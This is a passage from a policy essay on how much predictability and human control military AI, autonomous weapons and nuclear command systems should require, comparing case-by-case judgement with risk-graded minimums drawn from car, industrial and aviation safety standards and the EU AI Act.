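In June 2026, NOTUS reported that President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the policy in 2022, told the outlet that the existing text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions while keeping their basic approach.

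The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on June 10 that would turn the phrase into law by requiring personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. NOTUS pointed out that it does not specify what the judgement should consist of.

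### Can users hold themselves to a standard?

The main objection to the case-by-case view is that a user who decides how much predictability is enough can always decide that the available amount is sufficient. Human Rights Watch (2023) raised a version of this objection to the American policy, complaining that the revised directive kept the 2012 wording on human judgement and missed an opportunity to make it clearer. It also noted that the directive allows sales abroad. A foreign buyer's officers would presumably decide for themselves what is appropriate.

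A loose standard can also become weaker without anyone rewriting it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, covers guidance on choosing targets that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The guidance describes current practice as a person initiating each action, and it also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An official could call either arrangement appropriate. The Pentagon said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

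Defenders of case-by-case judgement can reply that the user is not the only judge. Lawyers review a weapon before anyone uses it. By law, commanders must then act as a reasonable commander would with the same information, so sincere confidence in a bad weapon is not a complete defence. After an attack, investigators can examine whether the user should have foreseen the result. Armies already use artillery and bombs under this system, and no treaty sets a minimum accuracy for shells.

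A thorough legal review could in effect set the required level of predictability and understandability for each intended use, and the reviewers would not be the people who want to launch the weapon. Spazian and colleagues say that reviewers would have to anticipate how the weapon performs in each proposed function and environment, work out how it could fail and with what effects, check that the training and test conditions match the places where the army means to use it, and judge whether its operators could respond to problems in time.

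The reviews are hard to check from outside. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's approval process or would go through it. Spazian and colleagues note that states conduct reviews differently and often in secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a published list of weaknesses. But because of it, other governments and the public cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected anything for not being "appropriate".

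According to Spazian and colleagues, existing tests are also poorly suited to finding an autonomous system's vulnerabilities or measuring its reliability. Without that information, the lawyers who review the weapon have to rely on the judgement of the people who built it.

Time is a further problem. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on weapons against drones that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. When one part of the department has cleared a system, the others must use its test results and approvals to speed up their own. If Wood is right that reliability depends on the place and the user, these borrowed approvals need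 particular care. The memo does permit a new safety review when a material change creates new risk, and it counts delivery as a success only once operators have the training to use the weapon lawfully and safely. Weapons that shoot at small drones may also be among the easier ones to review quickly, though their falling shots can still cause harm.

Review and command responsibility can weaken each other if reviewers and commanders each rely on the other to catch problems. Commanders traditionally assume that the weapons they receive are lawful, as William Boothby noted for the Lieber Institute. Reviewers may clear a weapon on the assumption that commanders will use it only where it works. If a review finds no specific fault and the weapon later fails in a way nobody foresaw, it may be difficult to blame anyone. As a partial answer, Spazian and colleagues suggest that a commander might be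 expected to anticipate harm in general, because some such failures are bound to happen.

An investigation can't help the people a weapon has already killed, but it can prevent similar deaths if its findings reach those who use the weapon next. Its independence also matters. After the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, the Pentagon announced an investigation, NDTV reported, which left the department to examine its own attack.

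## The case for minimums that rise with the risk

Although context matters, the judgement need not be left to whoever is about to launch. Governments could sort contexts into classes in advance and set a minimum for each. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, favour grading partly because they see a practical problem with the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Predictability is a spectrum, and the weapons armies would actually use lie somewhere in the middle, so it is hard to say where a ban should begin. They also treat predictability as one risk factor among several. A highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm, like the interceptor drones over an empty sea.

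In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini worked out what the classes might look like. They grade human control rather than predictability, but in their scheme, the harder a weapon's behaviour is to predict, the more its users have to decide for themselves.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think a uniform rule will be too loose for some weapons or too strict for others. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That may be true of an attack on a depot that planners have already found and mapped, but not of a munition that spends hours searching for targets, because civilians may arrive after launch. A rule that a person must choose every target would ban anti-missile guns, whose lawfulness had not been disputed. The United States responds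 to this difficulty with the flexible word "appropriate", whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that governments need several definite rules.

### Rules with an "if" and a "then"

In their view, human control must serve three purposes for any weapon. It must act as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, ensure that someone can answer for a breach of the law, and leave decisions about people's lives, bodies and property to a moral agent, which a machine is not. Each rule sets out how to achieve these purposes in one kind of situation.

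The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. The mission is defined by whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether it goes after targets that people have already located or ones it comes across, and whether those targets are people, crewed vehicles or unoccupied objects. The location is described by how quickly conditions change, whether civilians or friendly forces are present, and whether the weapon may meet an enemy's autonomous systems. The description of how the weapon works covers abilities that make it harder to predict or control, such as loitering, learning its own decision rules or moving in a swarm.

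The "then" part sets one of five levels of human control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The levels range from a person selecting every target to a weapon left alone after activation. Under their default, a person must choose the target, either unaided or from alternatives that software suggests. Any looser control requires an exception that states have agreed internationally and written down for specific types of weapon and specific uses.

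They suggest a few exceptions. When planners have already identified a fixed target, it could be enough for a person to approve the attack after checking that nothing relevant has changed. They would also require at least this approval for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in empty places such as deserts or the high seas, because someone still has to check whether the combatants have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. For purely defensive weapons, it might be enough for a person to supervise and be able to veto an attack. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm always counts in favour of the strict default.

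The ICRC's proposal would let an army use a new kind of weapon, within limits, unless one of the bans covers it, but under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules a person has to choose the new weapon's targets until other governments agree to something looser. This default is an advantage when nobody can foresee what engineers will build next. It could also let reluctant governments block a sensible exception by withholding their agreement. The military powers might respond by staying out of the treaty, and Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that some of them, including the United States, had opposed a binding one.

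The scheme also sets a minimum for every class. Designers must give operators understandable information about how the machine processes data, and an explanation of why it suggests or is about to take an action. Amoroso and Tamburrini say a weapon that fails these conditions is incompatible with meaningful control, and they observed in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly failed them. They allow that defences against sudden attacks may need a special regime, since no crew can follow an explanation in a split second. Instead, the display might colour incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles.

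### The three examples under the rules

The warship's gun passes because it only defends, it shoots at missiles, and a sailor can stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini name the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and the German MANTIS as weapons that could operate under supervision when armies use them to defend against incoming fire. But their exception is based on the gun's function and includes little about its surroundings. In a strait full of fishing boats and airliners, a good rule would need a second condition, perhaps a narrower firing arc or a minimum target speed.

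The loitering munition at the edge of the town fails every relevant test. It is on the offensive, it searches for targets that nobody has located, the vehicles have people in them, and civilians share the road. It could still fly and search by itself and show its crew what it finds, but the crew would have to choose the vehicle. It would then no longer be an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, and it would need a working radio link at the moment of decision. Over open steppe, the rules for empty places would allow a person merely to approve each attack, but because the munition loiters, the requirement moves back towards having a person choose the target. The crew there may be able to foresee the effects perfectly well, so the rules are stricter than the ban on indiscriminate attacks requires.

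Whether the targeting software meets the default depends on what the screen shows the analyst. If the analyst sees several possible targets, with the imagery behind them, and chooses among them, it does. If the software shows one target at a time and the analyst clicks to accept it, the software is really selecting and the analyst approving, which needs an exception. For interpretability, Amoroso and Tamburrini also want people to have access to the sources of information that the system uses, so a marker on a map with a score beside it would not be enough.

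Two borderline cases show how fine the distinctions can be. In the first, a pilot fires a salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same one. Each missile picks its own tank, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still count this as a human choice because the pilot has already identified the whole group. In the second, a missile such as the British Brimstone searches a "kill box", an area that the operator has marked out, and attacks what it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't count this as a human choice because the operator has not chosen the targets, and must only believe that there are some in the box.

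An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could operate only in autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that would let a person select the target with a laser. The missile had not become less predictable, but the air force wanted more human control in that war. This is some evidence that armed forces can work with requirements that vary by setting.

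### How engineers grade cars, factories and aircraft

Civilian engineers have tied requirements to classes of risk for decades. The closest parallel is ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. For each hazard that a failure could cause, engineers rate severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter) and controllability. Controllability refers to control by the driver, not the car's electronics, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains. Engineers then look up the combination in a grid, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces. The result is either a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

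| Severity | Control by the driver | Very low exposure (E1) | Low exposure (E2) | Medium exposure (E3) | High exposure (E4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light or moderate injuries (S1) | Easy (C1) | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| Light or moderate injuries (S1) | Normally possible (C2) | QM | QM | QM | A |
| Light or moderate injuries (S1) | Hard or impossible (C3) | QM | QM | A | B |
| Severe injuries, survival probable (S2) | Easy (C1) | QM | QM | QM | A |
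| Severe injuries, survival probable (S2) | Normally possible (C2) | QM | QM | A | B |
| Severe injuries, survival probable (S2) | Hard or impossible (C3) | QM | A | B | C |
| Survival uncertain, or death (S3) | Easy (C1) | QM | QM | A | B |
| Survival uncertain, or death (S3) | Normally possible (C2) | QM | A | B | C |
| Survival uncertain, or death (S3) | Hard or impossible (C3) | A | B | C | D |

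A total of 10 across the three class numbers gives a rating of D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the steering locks at motorway speed, the rating is D because people may die, motorway driving is common and the driver can do very little. If it locks at walking pace in a car park, the driver can brake and any injury is likely to be light, so ordinary quality control suffices. The letter determines how rigorously the maker has to design and check the parts involved. There is also a numerical target for random hardware faults, which for D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

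IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants. Engineers using it estimate the risk a hazard would pose without protection, decide how much a safety function must reduce that risk, and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. Each level corresponds to a range of failure rates.

| Level | Function in frequent or continuous use: one dangerous failure in | Function in rare use: one failure in |
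|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 10 to 100 calls |
| 2 | 1 million to 10 million hours | 100 to 1,000 calls |
| 3 | 10 million to 100 million hours | 1,000 to 10,000 calls |
| 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 10,000 to 100,000 calls |

A munition that picks the wrong vehicle in 5 searches out of 100 would be in the lowest band for rarely used functions. The comparison is loose, but it gives an idea of how far such a weapon falls short of what a chemical plant would accept for a valve that protects its neighbours.

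In aviation, the more harm a failure could do, the lower its permitted rate. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, sorts failures of aircraft systems into those with no safety effect and those that are minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. In the figures that certification engineers use, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. Demonstrating such rates by testing is a separate and serious difficulty.

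The three ratings for cars correspond roughly to features of a military mission: severity to the stakes, exposure to the environment, and controllability to the form of human control. Severity matches the stakes only partly, because mission criticality also includes the value of success. The car ratings do not measure that value, so the importance of an ambulance's journeys does not justify giving it weaker brakes.

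By this logic, a munition near the town would rate D if nobody could stop it. It would rate A over steppe where civilians hardly ever pass, and a reliable abort button could lower the requirement there to ordinary quality control. Unlike a carmaker, which rates a hazard once for all the roads its customers may drive on, an army decides where it launches, so a weapon's class can change from one mission to the next.

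The car grid also leaves out errors that occur without a malfunction, and it leaves out adversaries. A recogniser can mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle with every component working as designed, a problem the car industry covers in a separate standard, ISO 21448. Road hazards such as black ice don't adapt to a car's weaknesses, but an enemy who discovers what confuses a recogniser will try to make that situation common. An exposure rating based on past frequencies can then be wrong by the following week. Amoroso and Tamburrini do better on this point, since their "if" part includes facts about the enemy's autonomous systems.

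### Transparency and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which covers software that can make opaque judgements about people, sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medicine. *Article 13*, the Act's transparency provision as published online by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", enough for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Similar instructions for the loitering munition would have to state that snow could change its accuracy.

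Oversight requirements vary more explicitly with context. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, overrule its output and stop it. If the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

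This requirement works like one of Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, but it has the kind of loophole they want to prevent. National law can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the check disproportionate, so the governments that use the software can excuse themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require other states to agree first.

These rules do not bind armies. The Act's provision on scope, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Article 2*, excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells the same image recogniser to hospitals and to an army must therefore still meet the rules for the hospital version. Blanchard and colleagues expect the Act to affect military systems indirectly, through components that serve both markets.

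As of December 2026, the two articles do not yet apply to anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set their start date at 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other European safety laws. One of its stated reasons is that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late. Legislators had agreed on classes of risk, and on words like "appropriate", well before anyone had finished working out what each class required in practice. The same could easily happen with a treaty on weapons.

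There is also no settled way for an inspector to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether overseers are effective. A checklist could confirm that a munition's console has an abort button, but only an experiment would show whether tired operators press it in time.

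### Too many kinds of battle?

The obvious objection is that war is too varied for a table of minimums. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) lists several hurdles for regulators: there are different kinds of autonomous weapons, the requirements for them are open to interpretation, richer and poorer organisations face different ethical problems, and the technology changes fast.

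Carmakers have trouble rating risk even though their conditions are far milder than those of war. Synopsys' *What is ASIL*, a guide from a supplier of chip-design software, says the car safety ratings depend too much on adverbs. "Usually" avoiding injury, for example, might mean 60 per cent of the time or 90. The likelihood of a hazard also varies by place, since a driver is much more likely to meet black ice in Canada than in Tahiti.

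Supporters of grading can reply that the classes need only be coarse. The car grid has 36 cells but only five results, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme need not be much bigger. Suppose it used five yes-or-no questions: is the weapon purely defensive, have people already located the target, are there people in the target, are civilians nearby, and does the weapon loiter, learn or swarm? The answers would give 32 combinations, but states would not have to negotiate all of them, because any combination without its own rule falls under the strict default.

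The law of war also offers a precedent. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons forbids, in all circumstances, using air-dropped incendiaries to attack a military objective inside a concentration of civilians. If the place and the weapon fit that description, the attack is banned. Lawyers can argue about what counts as a concentration, but there is little doubt that a city centre does.

The car industry dealt with some of its vague adverbs by publishing worked examples. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), from the engineers' association SAE, gives a rating method and sample results, but only for collision hazards in systems that control a vehicle's motion. The fictional battle situations that UNIDIR has collected for legal exercises could serve a similar purpose if governments agreed on how to rate them.

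The number of combinations is therefore a weaker objection than it seems. A stronger one is that somebody still has to answer the questions, and the commander will usually be the one who answers the question about civilians. Rules that depend on those answers bring back self-judgement, the main weakness of the case-by-case view, though in a milder form. Investigators can often establish afterwards, from imagery and witnesses, whether there were civilians on a road, while the question of whether a weapon was predictable enough leaves far more room for excuses. Amoroso and Tamburrini also mention a proposal that states keep records of every engagement and hand them to a treaty organisation when there is good evidence of illegal autonomous operation.

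A weapon's risk class can also change in flight. A munition launched over steppe may drift to the edge of a town before it finds a target. The sensible rule would classify it by the most dangerous place it can reach, which would give crews a reason to set tighter boundaries.

Blanchard and colleagues try a more numerical version, but its wide likelihood bands can hide large differences in risk, a problem that yes-or-no classes avoid. Their example matrix has five grades of severity, from minimal to major, and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide. Each combination is rated negligible, low, high or extreme. A moderate harm with a likelihood between 40 and 60 per cent is rated high, but a serious harm with a likelihood below 20 per cent is rated negligible, and even a major one is rated only low. A weapon that hit a bus on one flight in six could therefore be rated negligible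 or low. The paper offers the matrix as a starting point, and the fault is easy to repair by splitting the lowest band, as the aviation figures do over many powers of ten.

They also admit that two assessors may rate the same weapon differently. They recommend that assessors state how strong the evidence behind each probability is, and treat a low probability that rests on weak evidence as if it were higher. This would be useful whichever grid governments choose. The munition's 95 correct identifications in 100 trials would be strong evidence on ground like that in the trials, but weak evidence in a town where nobody had tested it. The crew could then use it less freely in the town, even before anyone had seen it make a mistake there.

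A harder disagreement concerns what to do once assessors have rated the risk. Blanchard and colleagues would compare it with what the international community is willing to tolerate, using a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, simplified here as W = (I × a) / (C × b). I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, C is how important the competing interest, such as national security, is in the case, and a and b are the general weights of the two. A high W favours protecting the principle. With equal weights, an interference of 4 against an interest of 4 gives a W of 1. If the interest rises to 16, W falls to 0.25, so the same weapon becomes easier to accept without being any more predictable.

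Blanchard and colleagues decline to put real numbers into the formula because people would see them as arbitrary. Even without numbers, the formula allows a lower required level when a mission is more important, which supporters of a fixed minimum reject. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow military reasons to count only as long as human control still serves its three functions, so a valuable target could not exempt a weapon from the requirements of its class.

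## How mission criticality changes the required level

Blanchard and colleagues would let an important mission lower the requirement, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would not. Part of the difficulty is that "critical" has two meanings. Commanders tend to call a mission critical when it has to succeed, while engineers call a system critical when its failure would do great harm. Both meanings can apply to a loitering munition that will pass a school on its way to an armoured column, if the column will overrun a garrison by nightfall unless something stops it. The possible harm is a reason to demand more predictability, and the value of success is a reason to accept less.

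Unlike carmakers, armies have to consider the value of success when they rate a risk, because the main reasons to launch a weapon that sometimes goes wrong are that the target is valuable and there is no better option.

### A threshold for a single use

Simple algebra shows how the two meanings combine. Suppose a commander is deciding whether to use a system once. Let p be the chance that it behaves as expected, B the value of success, and H the harm if it does not. Let A be the value of the best alternative, such as using another weapon, waiting, or calling off the attack. A is zero if the alternative changes nothing and negative if it results in a loss.

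On average, using the system is worth pB − (1 − p)H. Use is worthwhile when this is at least as good as the alternative:

pB − (1 − p)H ≥ A

Adding H to both sides gives p(B + H) ≥ A + H. Dividing by B + H gives the threshold:

p ≥ (A + H) / (B + H)

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has a common scale for comparing destroying a radar with killing a bus full of people, so only the direction and rough size of the changes matter.

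| Situation | B | H | A | Lowest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A munition hunts an armoured vehicle on a road with some civilian traffic | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The same hunt beside a crowded bus station | 10 | 990 | 0 | 0.99 |
| The same road, but the target is a radar that protects a whole front | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A ship's gun, when a missile is about to hit the ship | 10 | 90 | −50 | 0.40 |
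| The first hunt again, but a guided missile could do nearly as well | 10 | 90 | 8 | 0.98 |

On the ordinary road, the crew should launch only if they expect the munition to behave properly at least nine times in ten. The munition that identified vehicles correctly in 95 of 100 trials would be good enough there if it performed as well as in the trials, but it would not be good enough beside the bus station. Each tenfold rise in the harm, H, adds roughly one more nine to the threshold, so an H of 9,990 would require 0.999.

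The radar has the opposite effect. Because success is worth six times as much, the crew could tolerate 40 failures in 100 instead of 10. The ship's crew could rationally fire even if they thought the gun would probably fail, because holding fire would mean a heavy loss.

When there is a good alternative to an AI system, the required level of predictability rises almost to certainty. If a guided missile could do nearly the same job, a riskier AI system offers little benefit. The rule on precautions in attack leads to a similar result when another weapon would spare civilians.

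Understandability is not in the formula, but it affects how much a user can trust any estimate of p. Suppose a crew think there is an even chance that the munition will perform as well on this road as it did in trials, with p at 0.95, and an even chance that something unfamiliar will reduce p to 0.60. Their best estimate is 0.775, below the threshold of 0.90. If they knew which features of a vehicle the recogniser responds to, they might be able to rule out the worse case, or confirm it and stay on the ground.

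The formula's result also depends heavily on who supplies the numbers. Civilians would suffer much of the harm in H, but the commander estimates it. A commander who sets H at 30 instead of 90 gets a threshold of 0.75 on the ordinary road, and would accept 25 failures in 100 instead of 10 with the same weapon and traffic.

### Urgency and necessity

In an urgent mission, the alternative to using the system is usually bad, which is why the ship's threshold is so low. Urgency also leaves less time to understand what the system is doing. HCSS (2025), a Dutch centre for strategic studies, compares operations under water and in space. An underwater vehicle often has to identify a threat or avoid a mine in real time, with little help from its operator, so HCSS gives priority to real-time explanations and the operator's trust. Decisions about avoiding collisions in space typically take hours or days,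 which leaves time for detailed audits before and after the mission.

Urgency is a better reason to shorten explanations during a mission than to leave operators ignorant of the system's limits. A sailor monitoring a ship's gun, for example, could have learned months before the mission which kinds of aircraft the gun tends to mistake for missiles.

The larger problem is that the apparent urgency may be false. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter, so the danger that seemed to justify firing did not exist. If the ship in the table has only a one in five chance of being under attack, the expected loss from holding fire falls from 50 to 10 and, with the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The crew's estimate of the danger may come from the same radar and software whose reliability is in question, in which case false alarms make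 using the system look more justified.

Armies can also make their own alternatives worse. A force that has bought no human-supervised weapons, or has run out of ordinary shells, will have a low A in nearly every battle. Each commander might conclude in good faith that a poorly understood weapon is better than nothing, even though decisions made years earlier caused the shortage. If necessity could always lower the required level, governments would have less reason to prepare better options.

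This argument is weaker for a country that has been invaded and had no time to prepare. When the alternative is defeat, A may be so low that almost any system seems worth using. This fits William Boothby's doubt that a strict rule would hold in a war for national survival.

### Where importance stops counting

If the target is valuable enough, the calculation permits attacks that the law forbids. Suppose the target is a headquarters worth 990, with H still at 90 and A at 0. The threshold falls to 90/1,080, or one in twelve. By this calculation, a commander could launch a munition into a town even with an eleven-in-twelve chance that it would hit something else.

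The rule of proportionality allows part of this trade because it weighs military advantage against civilian harm, but the ban on indiscriminate attacks applies however great the advantage. A crew that expects to miss eleven times out of twelve, and cannot predict what it will hit instead, is hardly directing its attack at the headquarters.

The required level near civilians is therefore the higher of the calculated threshold and a legal minimum that the mission's importance cannot lower. The law gives no figure for that minimum. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty needed to engage a target as one particular threshold. The calculation suggests that a single figure would describe the whole requirement poorly, since the same weapon needs 0.90 on one road and 0.99 beside a bus station, though a single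 figure might still describe the legal minimum.

Some weapons can meet that minimum without working well. For the experimental interceptors over an empty sea, with B at 10 and H at 1, the threshold is about 0.09.

The calculation also differs from the law because it averages good and bad outcomes, so many successful strikes can offset a few disastrous ones. On the ICRC's reading of proportionality, a commander who can foresee that a munition will hit a full bus on some stretch of its route cannot justify that strike by the tanks the munition may destroy elsewhere.

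The table gives some support to case-by-case judgement. Its thresholds range from 0.40 to 0.99, so no single value of p would suit all five situations. A government that required 0.99 everywhere would leave the ship defenceless, but lowering that single threshold to 0.40 would allow reckless attacks beside the bus station.

But a commander has to estimate B and A under pressure, and has the most reason to exaggerate them. Officials can assess much of H beforehand from the size of the warhead, the area the weapon can reach and the civilians who live there. This favours setting a minimum level of predictability for each class of possible harm, rising with the harm and never below the legal minimum. Commanders could still demand more predictability than the minimum, but they could not accept less on the grounds that the target was valuable.

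In his article for the Lieber Institute, Boothby expects thresholds that would work much like this. National policy would set them for each class of system and weapon reviewers would apply them, so they would exist before anyone knew how much a commander wanted to strike a particular target.

Such a rule would sometimes prevent a worthwhile attack. If the class for that road required 0.90 and the munition reached 0.80, the crew could not attack the radar, even though their honest threshold was 0.60. Governments could make this less common by writing exceptions in advance for recurring situations, such as defending a ship against missiles. They would still have to forgo some worthwhile attacks to avoid relying on estimates made during combat.

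### Supply, maintenance and office work

Much military AI has no direct role in decisions to attack. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts when equipment will need servicing, routes supply convoys, allocates spare parts, helps with recruitment or supports finance and procurement. Armies often adapt these tools from civilian products.

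The threshold for such work can be low. Suppose software advises a mechanic to replace a lorry's fuel pump early. Correct advice prevents a breakdown, which is worth 10, and wrong advice wastes a pump worth 5. With A at zero, following the advice is worthwhile when p is at least 5/15, or about 0.33. The mechanic hardly needs an explanation, because anyone can inspect the old pump on the bench.

Suppose the same software advises skipping the inspection of a helicopter's gearbox. Correct advice saves a day's work, but wrong advice could kill the crew. With B at 10 and H at 990, the threshold is 0.99, as high as for the munition beside the bus station. The threshold rises further because the ordinary inspection is a good alternative. A rule that exempted all "logistics" software would treat the fuel pump and the gearbox alike. A better rule would be based on what happens when someone acts on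 a wrong output.

Small errors can also add up. A supply-planning system that gets one delivery of tyres wrong does little harm, but one that makes the same mistake for every brigade could stop an advance. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that even administrative systems help an armed force mobilise, and so face enemy threats just as front-line targets do. A peacetime estimate of H may therefore be too low in war.

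Medical software is harder to classify. Persi Paoli and colleagues include diagnostic tools for deployed forces among the support functions, but a wrong diagnosis can kill a patient. The care available without the tool also matters more than usual. A doctor in a well-staffed hospital has little need for a doubtful tool, but a medic with nobody to call might reasonably use it, provided they know which conditions it tends to miss.

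### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are at the other end of the scale. Boothby would perhaps require complete confidence here, a score of ten out of ten, and he suggests the same for a state's decision to resort to force at all. In the formula, setting H to one million, B to 10 and A to zero gives a threshold of 0.99999. The threshold reaches exactly 1 only when the alternative is as good as success. Nobody could test a launch system in enough real nuclear crises to show that it meets either threshold.

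Handing the decision to a machine instead of a head of government saves only minutes, which helps little unless those minutes determine whether the country can respond at all. People make terrible mistakes too, but replacing them would be reasonable only with good evidence that the machine made fewer, and nobody can collect that evidence.

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, lists statements by seven of them. The table gives a recent or representative statement for each, with a later one from India reported in The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

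| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Joint paper with France and the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on use |
| France | The same joint paper, noted again in its 2026 national report | The same |
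| China | Joint affirmation with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement in "a decisive role" |
| India | Statement at the United Nations, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a 2024 UN resolution on military AI | Decisions on nuclear use |

The fact sheet contains no pledge from Israel or North Korea, and the pledges it does contain differ in scope. China and India refer to the decision, while the three Western powers also include the actions that inform it. That addition matters because a leader can make the decision in person and still depend on a machine for every fact behind it.

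Suppose early-warning software mistakes sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust in satellite data and reports incoming missiles. An officer passes on the report, and a president orders a response. People acted at each step, but human control did not prevent the error. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI outside the launch decision may give leaders false confidence in their information. Early-warning software should therefore have to meet nearly the same standard of predictability and understandability as AI used in the launch decision, unless leaders can check its reports against independent evidence.

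The pledges remain political statements without agreed rules. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, the nuclear powers have no common definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not discussing how to enforce the principle. SIPRI (2026) surveyed the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States and had to use technical, media and industry reports as well as official documents because official policy was unclear.

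Attempts to turn the promises into a common commitment have had mixed results. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

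The governments that voted against a principle they had already endorsed may have objected to other states supervising how they apply it. On a companion resolution about military AI in general, the American delegation warned against "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The nuclear text's wider scope may also have mattered, since it covers whole command systems rather than only the decision to launch.

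The five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Negotiators had already dropped the language on AI in nuclear command from the draft, according to InDepthNews. Only Russia had opposed it in earlier versions.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, after the two met in Shenzhen, the US government said they had agreed that humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions. Neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The wording covers more than nuclear weapons but does not define "major".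 At a meeting in early December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

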